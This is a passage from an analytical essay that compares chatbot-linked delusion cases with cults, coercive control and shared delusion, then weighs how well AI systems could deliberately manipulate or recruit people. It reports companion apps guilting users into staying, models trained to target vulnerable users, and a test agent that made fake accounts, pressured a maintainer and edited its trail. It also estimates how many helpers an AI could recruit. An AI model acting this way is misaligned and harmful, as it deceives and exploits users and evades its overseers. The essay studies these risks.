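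Barker also found that the public greatly overestimated the church's success. When she said on the radio that it had fewer than 150 members in Britain, indignant listeners called in, including a campaigner who knew of hundreds who had joined. Both could have been right, because members left so quickly. A running total of chatbot victims can similarly overstate how many people are affected at any one time if many of them recover within weeks.

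### Coercive control and shared delusion

Coercive control is a pattern of domination within a relationship. The sociologist Evan Stark, who did most to establish the idea, described how an abusive partner isolates, monitors, humiliates and threatens a woman, and takes over her money and daily routine. He saw the central harm as a loss of freedom, which can occur without serious violence. A woman can also be trapped without believing anything the abuser says.

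That makes the idea useful for crisis cases in which the main harm isn't a false belief, such as those where a chatbot allegedly discouraged a user from confiding in his family. But a chatbot can't punish disobedience the way a controlling partner can. It can't take a user's car keys, empty their bank account or follow them to work, and the user can close the window at any time.

Shared delusion, or *folie à deux*, can develop without threats. According to Astral Codex Ten, the healthy companion typically lives with the psychotic person and rarely talks to anyone else. The companion adopts the delusion much as people adopt other beliefs from those around them, and so is less likely to have hallucinations, disorganised speech or disturbed sleep. Separation alone usually cures the companion.

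This suggests a test for chatbot cases. A user in the companion's position should have few symptoms besides the delusion and should recover once the conversations stop. A user who is the one with the illness will probably need treatment. Ms. A, who had racing thoughts, fits the companion's role less well than the press cases with delusions but no hallucinations. The roles may also be hard to tell apart if the user and the chatbot amplify each other's ideas.

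This test is often hard to interpret because other things change at the same time. In Reboot's *Surviving AI Psychosis*, the writer left hospital within a week of starting to sleep again and credits sleep and medication for the recovery, so it is unclear how much separation from the chatbot helped.

### Where the cases match and where they don't

| Feature | High-control group | Controlling partner | Shared delusion | Typical crisis case |
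|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Often heavy during recruitment | Common early on | Not needed | Constant |
| Isolation | The group replaces family and friends | The partner restricts contact | The pair already live apart from others | Common, sometimes with the chatbot's encouragement |
| Control of information | Leaders limit outside sources | The partner monitors calls and messages | The companion hears few other views | None enforced |
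| Exclusive understanding | Only the group has the truth | Only the partner really cares | Only the pair can see what is happening | Common in the chat logs |
| Obstacles to leaving | Loss of home, friends or income | Threats, money, children | A shared household | Emotional appeals from some apps |
| A leader with aims | Yes | Yes | A dominant person, who usually believes the delusion | Usually no |
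| A group | Yes | No | No, only two people | Usually no |

Flattery is only a partial similarity between the chatbot cases and cults. Cults may attract people with praise, but thought reform then attacks their confidence. Lifton emphasised guilt and shame, and *Extreme Influence* lists intense psychological attack on a person's sense of self among the defining features of coercive persuasion. By contrast, chatbots in the crisis cases mostly told users they were brilliant, sane or chosen. They resemble the hosts at Barker's workshops much more than the interrogators Lifton studied.

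How often isolation appears in the evidence depends on who reports the case. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* found it in 84.4% of the 90 reports about someone else, but in only 30.5% of the 95 reports by users about themselves. Compulsive use showed the reverse pattern, appearing in 4.4% of reports about others and 21.1% of users' own. Relatives notice when someone stops calling them, but compulsion is more apparent to the user. Relatives may also be more likely to report a case once the person has cut them off. Barker found the same problem in accounts of religious groups, where members, opponents and the media each selected the facts that suited their interests.

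A chatbot cannot control what else a user reads, and Allan Brooks was able to consult a second chatbot. But Singer argued that a group could control members who still went to work every day by filling their lunch hours and evenings with chanting and other duties. Similarly, a person who talks to a chatbot for ten hours a day has little time for other sources, even though nobody has forbidden them.

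Many of the theories in the chat logs combine mystical ideas with a claim to perfect logic, as does the kind of doctrine Lifton called "sacred science." Users' talk of spirals and recursion also resembles the jargon he described. In thought reform, however, the doctrine exists before recruits arrive, and they have to give up their own ideas to fit it. In most crisis cases, the user brought at least part of the idea, and the chatbot developed it into something like a doctrine for one person.

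The most important difference may be that a lone chatbot user has no group. An organised peer group is another defining feature in *Extreme Influence*, and it keeps up the pressure when the leader is absent. It can also make members more useful to a leader, because they can watch, train and replace one another. Without a group to reinforce it, the user's belief might be easier to shake once the conversations stop. But he also has no fellow members who might confide their doubts to him.

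Alexander points out that psychiatrists don't usually call a belief delusional if many people in someone's community share it. A cult member who expects the world to end may therefore be considered religious, while a chatbot user who reached the same belief alone may be considered psychotic. Comparing the number of diagnoses could make chatbots look more dangerous than cults even if both changed people's beliefs equally.

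There are exceptions. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* describes an online subculture whose members treat AI as conscious and as a source of deeper truth, and some users campaign for their chatbots. The psychiatrist Tom Pollak describes a more organised example in *Spiralware*. He writes that the mystic Robert Edward Grant announced an AI called The Architect to about 700,000 Instagram followers in early 2025. It was a version of ChatGPT that, by one account, Grant had trained on his own writings about sacred geometry and ancient civilisations.

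The Architect later became a paid feature on a streaming service. Grant also led a pilgrimage to Stonehenge and Glastonbury for paying participants, who usually consulted the chatbot through a phone that someone held up. Here there is a leader, a doctrine and a group, and the chatbot delivers the leader's message. Pollak doesn't claim that the Architect has harmed anyone, so this example shows the features missing from the crisis cases but isn't a crisis case itself.

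### Apps that resist a goodbye

Some companion apps, which offer ongoing friendship or romance with a chatbot, do try to stop people from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps. They had a language model play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the chatbot, and then send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times with each app, and two people judged whether each reply to the farewell was emotionally manipulative.

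| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37.4% excludes Flourish, a wellness app that the researchers had expected to behave well. With Flourish included, the rate is 31.2%. In about a third of the manipulative replies, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon, and in 13% it suggested that the user couldn't leave without its permission.

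These replies came after only four exchanges, so they didn't depend on a long relationship. The companies may not have planned them, though. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and someone may have written a few of them to be possessive. Still, many of these companies earn more when people stay longer, which gives them a motive to leave such behaviour alone. That motive is the nearest thing to a cult leader's aim in an ordinary chatbot relationship, but it is a motive to keep the user talking, whatever he believes.

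De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. They could leave at any time after that.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time before leaving | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
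| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Plea that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

All five kept people longer, but the most effective, which worked through curiosity, added only 82 seconds. Anger also led people to send more messages, though not to stay longer, while guilt and enjoyment explained none of the increase. In a review of 250 of the conversations that continued, 75.4% of participants had repeated that they were leaving, and many were just being polite to the chatbot.

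These obstacles are weak compared with losing a home or facing a violent partner. They could matter more to someone who has confided in the same companion for a year, because guilt usually depends on an established bond and these participants had talked with theirs for only 15 minutes. Heavy users may also encounter the tactics more often. In three other sets of chatbot conversations, 12 to 23% included a goodbye, but the share exceeded half among some of the longest conversations. The audit did not include ChatGPT, the chatbot in most of the best-documented crisis cases.

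### Arguments over the comparison

Pollak (2026) thinks the comparison with cults and abusive relationships is apt, and worries mainly about its implications. He argues that coercive control has always taken a great deal of work, and one leader can manipulate only so many followers. A chatbot is always available, remembers what people tell it and can talk to millions of them separately. Outsiders would also find the control harder to notice, since there is no compound to investigate. He imagines a guru's chatbot that showers a follower with affection for hours and then tells him he is worthless unless he leaves his family. Most present cases lack the doctrine, intent and attacks on the self that such a product would have, so they are poor evidence of how well it would work.

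The philosopher Lucy Osler emphasises how the chatbot cases differ from cults. In *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (Nautilus, 2026), she says that sharing a delusion with other people usually takes much effort or bad luck, whereas a chatbot is already on the user's phone. Other people also have their own contact with the world, even when they encourage a false belief. A chatbot keeps the conversation centred on the user and has to accept much of what he says about his life without checking it. If she is right, the comparison with cults can make the danger look too small, because it draws attention to charismatic leaders and away from ordinary, pleasant conversations.

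The comparison with cults and coercive control is more useful for understanding the consequences of these cases than their causes. A man who has stopped seeing his friends and trusts only one source may need much the same help whether that source is a guru or a chatbot. But his resemblance to a cult member doesn't show that he was deliberately recruited.

The brainwashing dispute also shows that exaggerating a persuader's power can do harm. In the 1970s, worried parents heard that their adult children had been subjected to techniques that were nearly irresistible and irreversible. Some paid tens of thousands of dollars or pounds to "deprogrammers", who kidnapped the converts and locked them up until they renounced the group. Barker says these converts would probably have left on their own, and that many went back more fanatical and no longer trusted their parents. If a family seizes a man's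 phone because they think he has no will of his own, they could likewise confirm what the chatbot has told him about them. Barker often had more success as a neutral outsider who understood both sides and could get them talking again.

The opposite mistake is to treat weak evidence for an effect as proof that there is none. Singer's opponents did this when they treated the rejection of one report as a rejection of the whole theory. People make a similar mistake when they argue that chatbots can't be very persuasive because nearly all users are fine. Nearly all of Barker's guests were fine too, yet about 40 in every thousand were still working full-time for the church two years later.

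## Reasoning from accidental influence to deliberate manipulation

Cult leaders and controlling partners want something from the people they influence. The chatbots in the crisis cases apparently didn't, and some people find that the most alarming thing about the cases. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Chatbots that weren't trying to change people's beliefs have changed them greatly.
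2. A system that was trying, with equal or greater ability, would do at least as well.
3. So the crisis cases set a minimum for what deliberate manipulation could achieve.

People make versions of this argument on AI safety forums. Some go further and expect a deliberate manipulator to be far more effective than today's chatbots, whose makers mostly want them to be helpful and honest. Others advise AI researchers to spend less time with chatbots, in case a hostile system tries to drive mad the people who might shut it down.

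*AI-Induced Psychosis*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the risk of human extinction from AI, argues that these cases matter because AIs induce psychosis "while seeming to know better" and despite their developers' efforts to stop them. It doesn't treat small harms now as a sign of larger ones later. Its argument is about how AI systems tend to behave, so it would hold even if they were only moderately persuasive.

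### How accidental the influence was

The first premise is probably true of some users. Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, for example, probably caused much of the change in his beliefs. In many other cases, an illness or an existing belief could explain much of the change. A few clear cases show that large changes are possible, but not that they are common.

The words "weren't trying" need qualifying, because a chatbot's effect on a user's beliefs can be accidental even though its appeal to him is not. Approval training rewards whatever people prefer, and OpenAI released its April 2025 update partly because users came back to it more often. Similarly, a food company that keeps whichever recipe people eat most of isn't trying to make anyone ill, but it is trying to get them to eat more. Training on user feedback can even teach a model to single out vulnerable users.

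This weakens the argument, because "nobody was even trying" suggests that most of a chatbot's possible influence is unused. If training already produces much of that influence, a deliberate manipulator has less to add.

How much less depends on the kind of influence. Companies have put much effort into making chatbots pleasant to talk to, so a manipulator may struggle to improve on that. But approval training doesn't reward convincing users of any particular claim, and it is mostly based on single replies rather than the results of months of conversation. A system that planned over months to instil one belief would be trying something this training has hardly covered.

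### Why flattery is poor evidence of steering

The second premise looks almost too obvious to dispute. A manipulator can always choose to flatter, so its best method must work at least as well as flattery does. For any one person and any belief X:

effect of the best method on belief in X ≥ effect of flattery on belief in X

This is true, but the crisis cases mostly show how far flattery moved people towards ideas they already leaned towards, not how it affects a belief that someone else chose. If a user doesn't already lean towards a belief, flattery could have no effect or even move them away from it, because an agreeable chatbot also agrees with the user's doubts, as the bot in the Bayesian model did.

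As an invented example, suppose a flattering chatbot makes 100 users in a million certain of something extraordinary. Of these, 5 believe that an AI is suffering and needs their help, and the rest believe other things, such as that they have a new theory of physics or that a neighbour is spying on them. A manipulator who could only flatter users would get 5 believers rather than 100 if he wanted them to believe in the suffering AI. He would get none if he wanted them to believe something that nobody leaned towards.

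The inequality also concerns the best available method, and a system with a goal may pick a worse one. In the DeepMind experiments, instructions to manipulate often added little. That doesn't refute the second premise, because the chatbots without those instructions also had a hidden goal. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much having a goal added.

A manipulator's goal can also expose the manipulation. Most flattering chatbots request little beyond more conversation, so users have little reason to suspect a motive. A manipulator who only wants to change an opinion may be able to hide that aim indefinitely, but one who wants money, a password or a favour eventually has to ask, and the request may make the person reconsider everything that came before. Smith and colleagues' software removed most of a chatbot's influence by naming its hidden motive. An ordinary request is a much weaker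 clue, so it would probably offer less protection.

### What a manipulator could do about it

A manipulative chatbot could agree with someone and flatter them for weeks, and start to steer them only once they trusted it. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that flattery can build such trust. But the chatbot in the trial never promoted a position of its own, so the trial doesn't show whether people would have kept trusting it after an unwelcome suggestion.

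The steering could also happen in small steps. Someone who thinks that AI might be conscious could come to believe that this chatbot is, then that it is suffering, then that its makers are to blame, and finally that he should do something about it. Each belief makes the next one easier to accept, but people can stop at any step. If half of those who reach each of the four steps accept it, about 6% complete all four. If 80% accept each step, about 41% complete all four.

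The persuasion experiments clearly showed that short steps against a person's initial view work, but that evidence does not depend on the crisis cases.

The manipulator could avoid most of the steering by choosing its targets. At the invented rate of 5 in a million, a billion users would include 5,000 who could come to believe in the suffering AI through flattery alone. This reply is good, but it accepts the objection. The cases suggest that a manipulator could choose a belief and take whoever responds, or choose a person and accept whatever he already leans towards, but they give little reason to think it could choose both.

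Finally, a manipulator could try many approaches and keep what works. This is how approval training produced flattery, and the same process could in principle find ways to instil a chosen belief. But it requires many people if success is rare. Suppose one approach succeeds with 1 person in 10,000 and another with 2 in 10,000. The manipulator would have to try each on about 235,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to find out what those people believed months later, which is harder than recording whether they came back the next day.

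A company with hundreds of millions of users could run such a trial, and perhaps so could an AI in control of the company's chatbot, but an AI working through a few stolen accounts couldn't. Someone who has to persuade one particular guard can't learn from failed attempts on that guard either, because the guard may report the first one.

### Ability, tendency and opportunity

Ability, tendency, and opportunity together make a manipulator dangerous. Ability is how far a system could change people if it tried. Tendency, which Akbulut and colleagues call propensity, is how often it tries. Opportunity is having what it needs from its surroundings, such as access to people, time with them, and nobody watching. Even a sound version of the minimum argument would establish only ability, because its second premise assumes a system that tries.

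In July 2026, a model tried to manipulate someone without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It gave them internet access and switched off filters that normally block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions.

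In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test, then made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

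AISI explains the deception as a by-product of the agent trying to complete its task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But it also went beyond what was permitted in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

AISI couldn't say at first whether the agent knew its targets were real. Mythos 5 had referred to them as "personas", and it is less worrying for an agent to deceive someone it believes is fictional than to knowingly deceive a person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this in October with simulated replays. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that an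 attack was out of bounds and would harm someone. But with all 16, it still carried on in every replay. When the notes also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it carried on in 3 of 25 replays.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning" because the model's bad arguments about the maintainer always favoured the conclusion that he was simulated, which allowed the model to continue. They think its motive was probably to finish the task, but say this is hard to establish.

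Some of the chatbot conversations show the same gap between what a model judges to be harmful and what it does. When Østergaard stopped pretending to be manic, ChatGPT explained the danger of what it had just been encouraging. This supports the lesson in *AI-Induced Psychosis* that a model's ability to recognise harm when asked is weak evidence that it will avoid causing it. However, a flattering chatbot and an agent pursuing a task may fail for different reasons.

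It is unclear how widespread the tendency is. Across 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 0.3% for the later Mythos 5.1. These were attempts to attack through software, which need not involve deceiving anyone. Recent Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so their lower rates may partly reflect caution while under observation.

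The scenarios also show why a model's opportunity to attack should be considered separately from its willingness. When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, such as trouble creating an account. Several other models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds. Two models that complete equally few attacks could therefore behave very differently once the obstacles are gone.

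The July test adds evidence of a tendency to manipulate, which the crisis cases lack, but it doesn't complete the minimum argument. The model in the test deliberately tried to manipulate someone and failed, whereas the chatbots in the crisis cases had large effects without any known attempt to manipulate. The test's target was also much more like a guard than a lonely user, since he controlled what went into the project and had reason to distrust strangers' code. One refusal doesn't show that such people are safe from manipulation, and AISI says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

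### How developers treat manipulation

Developers have disagreed about whether manipulation belongs among the most severe risks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers tracked by its Preparedness Framework, leaving it to rules on how its models behave and how customers may use them. That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. The threshold concerns what a person could do with a model, so a model that manipulated people on its own initiative, as Mythos 5 tried to, raises a further problem.

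Google has since tested its Gemini 3 Pro model for manipulation using the methods that Akbulut and colleagues describe, and has published the results. Akbulut and colleagues also report that several developers, including Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, refer to manipulation or related ideas in documents about their models. Mentioning manipulation is a much weaker commitment than setting a threshold at which a company must act.

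Any threshold based on severe harm is difficult to test before release, because researchers can't ethically cause such harm to volunteers. Akbulut and colleagues instead measured small changes, such as a donation from a £3 bonus. Counting manipulative replies is easier, but the count is an unreliable guide to their effect. Developers also can't safely assume that results from one country apply in others. In the DeepMind study, 22 of 24 comparisons between participants in India and those in Britain or the United States showed a significant difference.

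The law has a similar difficulty. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. They argue that developers should also measure attempts at manipulation, because trying to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if it fails. By that standard, Mythos 5 wronged the maintainer even though he never accepted the code.

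Manipulation attempts are also hard to measure if the model's reasoning makes them look innocent. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's invalid reasoning would have made it seem justified.

### The version that survives

After these objections, the argument needs narrower premises:

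1. Agreeable chatbots have helped to move some users a long way towards beliefs or actions they already leaned towards.
2. A system that wanted people to go that way could be just as agreeable, and could also look for those most likely to respond.
3. So, given access to as many users for as long, it could probably move at least as many of them.

This version is sound enough to take seriously. It doesn't require the system to be more persuasive than the chatbots people already use, and it allows that training for approval may already have produced most of the influence flattery can have. The word "probably" is there because the system might reveal its aim by asking for something.

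The crisis cases set no minimum for a hostile system's ability to instil beliefs that almost nobody leans towards, and only a tiny minimum for its chance of unbalancing a person chosen in advance. Scott Alexander loosely estimates that 1 in 10,000 users a year are affected. If the chatbot caused every case in that estimate, and one particular AI researcher were a typical user, a hostile system that merely copied today's chatbots would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of unbalancing that researcher in a year. A claim that the danger to that researcher is much greater needs evidence that a system can steer people who are on their guard, which the crisis cases don't provide.

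## Judging whether a susceptible minority would be enough

An AI looking for accomplices can take whoever responds, so the typical person's resistance is little comfort. If it talks to a billion people, a method that fails with 99.99% of them still works on 100,000.

The argument holds only if the AI can find those few people without alarming everyone else. An AI that tried to manipulate all its users would soon attract complaints.

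### Models that single out vulnerable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, first showed that training on users' approval could make a model behave harmfully only towards vulnerable users. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and repeatedly adjusted it towards replies that earned a thumbs-up from users played by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs. Vulnerable users approved of replies that encouraged the urge, while the rest preferred sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them and behaved well with everyone else.

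Simple arithmetic helps explain why a vulnerable minority of 2% could be enough. Suppose that encouragement gains one point from a vulnerable user and loses one from anyone else. A model that encouraged everybody would average 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 points per user, so training would suppress the behaviour. A model that encouraged only the vulnerable users would average 0.02 points. Training therefore rewards targeting however small the minority is, as long as the model can recognise its members. If it recognised 90% of them, targeting would lose more points than it gained once the model also encouraged more than about 1.8% of the other users.

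Vulnerable users were easy to recognize in the experiment, because each user came with a description, and the descriptions of vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. But the model still learned to target these users when the researchers left gullibility out of the descriptions, so it could use other cues.

When 2% of users were vulnerable, standard tests missed the problem, and the trained model scored no worse than the original for sycophancy or toxicity. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, which helped in some settings and backfired in others. For example, a booking assistant had learned to lie about failed bookings because users disliked hearing about errors. When trained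 with the filter, it stopped lying but talked users out of the trip instead.

These models were trained to win users' approval, not to recruit accomplices, and no real person took their advice. Real vulnerable people might be harder to recognise, or might not reward harmful replies. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges, and training on longer ones became unstable. Williams and colleagues reply that their result matters if even a small fraction of real users would reward such replies. That seems likely, since Claude users gave unusually high ratings to conversations that risked distorting their view of reality.

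Training on real users' reactions has since produced milder effects. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live test in which the most strongly trained model received 28% more "Love" reactions than the original. The largest gains were in emotional uses such as companionship and relationship support. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) avoided training directly on thumbs-up ratings, partly because users often gave them at the end of a conversation, when flattery was common. Neither result shows a model singling out vulnerable people.

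*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of targeting. The researchers gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant in 540 everyday decisions, each with two options. They recorded which option a model recommended freely, then told it to promote the other in instructions hidden from the customer. In one example, an airline customer short of money was choosing between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The model had recommended the refund in all 20 trials, but when instructed to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

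To test for targeting, the researchers compared customers who disclosed a problem with otherwise identical customers who said the opposite. Fourteen of the models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 exploited distress or money worries to do it. Among the nine openly available models, the rate of exploitation was 10.4 percentage points higher when customers disclosed money trouble than when they said money was no issue. For distress, the difference was 6.7 points. Disclosing that they had nobody to talk to made no difference, although isolation is common in the crisis cases.

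Two newer OpenAI models behaved better. GPT-5.4-mini often promoted the goal but was less likely to exploit customers who were short of money, and GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted it. Developers can therefore probably prevent this behaviour. The study measured only single replies to invented customers, so it shows that many models will target vulnerable people when given a goal, but not that those people would comply.

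### What people have done for chatbots

Some users have worked hard for chatbots without pay. They spread the "seed" prompts described earlier and share what *The Rise of Parasitic AI* calls "spores", files that define a chatbot's persona so that another chat or model can recreate it. They have also founded forums and websites and campaigned for AI rights. Some paste messages between chatbots so that they can talk to each other. In one such exchange, the chatbots switched to base64, a simple encoding that their users may not have been able to read. The decoded messages included daily posting targets and recruitment roles such as "Glyph Seeder".

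In the original post, Lopez called such projects "a very consistent development". CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a March 2026 update, puts them at about 30% of cases. That figure is based on people who posted publicly about their chatbots, so the share among all users with similar beliefs is probably even lower.

In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected, one user tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet. Another asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards, then pasted it into many new conversations. The second user was clearly doing something for the chatbot, but the first may have been pursuing their own mission.

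A reader of Lopez's post objected that people who think a chatbot is conscious and in trouble may simply be trying to help it. Lopez agreed that most of these people had good motives, but thought that chatbots had also inflated their sense of their own importance. If the reader is right, an AI looking for help might get it from kind people, who are much more common than people losing touch with reality.

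The most drastic acts don't fit this pattern. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen and was later arrested with a crossbow. The chatbot called the plan "very wise", and the judge found that its encouragement was part of the reason he acted. But the plan was his own, and there is no sign that he was acting for the chatbot.

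### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The largest effort on a chatbot's behalf began on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. In January 2026, OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that some users planned street protests at the company's offices, and razomua.media's *Over 22,000 signatures to keep GPT‑4o* reported that a petition had passed 22,000 signatures. OpenAI removed the model on 13 February.

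*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts and used a language model to classify them. Of the posts, 22,879 included a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, and each of these could count towards two categories.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust in GPT-4o or a relationship with it | 36.7% |
| Its style and the quality of its replies | 30.6% |
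| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Public interest and ethics | 25.2% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11.4% |

Affection was the most common reason people gave for keeping GPT-4o, but many made arguments that would suit any discontinued product. One petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, appealed to the company "as paying customers". In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) found a similar mixture in 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model. One user wrote of a named companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." About 13% described relying on the model for work or other practical tasks.

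Others suspect that GPT-4o contributed to the campaign for its return. CivAI quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who found it unsettling that many of the messages asking for the model back were "clearly written by 4o". Lopez at first thought the model had inspired such a campaign by luck, but is no longer sure.

If GPT-4o recruited these people, their chat logs should show it bringing up its retirement and asking for help. Wu and Lai studied public posts, which can't show this. Roon's observation is weak evidence of recruitment, because someone who asks GPT-4o to draft a complaint will also send a message that GPT-4o clearly wrote. The model's training had ended before OpenAI announced the retirement, so it could have learned about the retirement only from users or the web. Affection and ordinary consumer protest probably explain nearly all of the campaign.

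A model can benefit from users' affection without having tried to exploit it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally responsive can lead users to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. Users' attachment to GPT-4o delayed its withdrawal by about six months. The second campaign to keep it failed, although it produced more posts than the first. By then, according to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o each day.

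### Estimating the number of helpers

A rough estimate of how many people would help an AI with a particular task multiplies four numbers:

expected helpers = users reached × share susceptible × share with the necessary access or skills × share who would follow through

The lowest value for susceptibility in the table below is Scott Alexander's strict yearly rate for AI psychosis. The highest is a little under the share of weekly users in whom OpenAI detected signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. The other values are guesses. With every factor at its middle value, the estimate is one helper. The last column shows the estimate when only one factor changes.

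| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Expected helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users reached | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion | 0.1 to 10 |
| Share susceptible | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 to 10 |
| Share with access or skills | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 2 | 0.005 to 250 |
| Share who follow through | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 5 | 0.2 to 4 |

The middle estimate of one helper means very little by itself. There would be 100,000 helpers if all four factors were high, but the AI would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding even one if all were low.

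The most important factor is the share of people with the necessary access or skills, which depends mainly on the task. With middle values for the other factors, the expected number of helpers is 250 if half of all adults could do the task. If only 1 person in 100,000 could, it is 0.005, or about a 1 in 200 chance of finding anyone. Even an AI with a billion users, of whom 1 in 1,000 were susceptible, would find only half a helper on average for a task that rare. A susceptible minority could therefore easily be enough for common tasks, but an AI that needed someone with rare access would be nearly as constrained as one that had to persuade a particular guard.

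### What could make the estimate wrong

Multiplying the shares assumes that susceptible people are as likely as anyone else to have useful access. They may be less likely, since some users in the crisis cases lost their jobs. But Ms. A was a medical professional, and Lopez's cases include successful software developers. People who work on AI may also spend more time with chatbots than most people do. Even if susceptible people were ten times less likely to have access, the correction would be small compared with the 50,000-fold range in the table.

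People in crisis would also be poor helpers for an AI. Allan Brooks began warning everybody he could find, which would undermine any plan that depended on secrecy. Enthusiasm can fade too. About half the accounts Lopez was tracking stopped posting about spirals after OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o.

But an AI wouldn't have to rely on people in crisis. Lopez considers psychosis the exception among these users, and 16 of the 60 people in Alexander's survey took up strange ideas but stayed mostly normal. Someone who is fond of a chatbot and still goes to work every day would be more dependable than someone in crisis, but would also have more to lose and would probably be more likely to refuse a dangerous request.

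An AI would also risk exposure through the people it misjudged. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of its 100 million users are susceptible, and it recognises 90% of them but wrongly picks out 1 in 1,000 of the rest. It would approach 9,000 susceptible people and about 100,000 others. If only 1 in 1,000 of those others went public, that would produce about 100 reports, in addition to any from relatives of the people who agreed to help.

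Milder influence would be harder to notice. Few people would contact a journalist because a chatbot recommended a voucher, and automated checks are unreliable. When Jiang and colleagues trained software to tell exploitative sales messages from ordinary ones, it was right 79% of the time when given only the reply. Language models without that training averaged at most 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. An AI that made only small, innocent-looking requests could probably avoid attention for much longer, but it would get less from each person.

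Perhaps the best objection is that an AI could more simply pay people. Krook describes AI agents that can hire workers through ordinary freelance sites, or through RentAHuman, a site built for the purpose. One agent advertised for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man in Barcelona. A paid worker doesn't need weeks of flattery and may never learn what the job is for. RentAHuman is still experimental, and some users call it a scam, but established sites already have workers with many skills.

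Paying people is therefore a strong alternative to persuading them for the everyday tasks that yield the most helpers in the estimate. Persuasion would matter more if the AI had no money, or if people who understood the request would refuse to do the task for pay. It could also matter where support has to be sincere. For example, OpenAI restored GPT-4o after complaints from subscribers, who could cancel their subscriptions, which hired protesters could not have done.

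## Scoring early predictions that AI would talk people into action

The idea that a machine could get people to act by talking to them is decades older than the crisis cases, and several writers described it in enough detail to compare with what has happened since. To score a prediction, we need to know whom the AI would influence, how fast, by what means, for what purpose, and how capable it would have to be. Most early texts leave out at least one of these. The texts are also famous partly because they now look relevant, so a good score is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems.

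### ELIZA and the illusion of understanding

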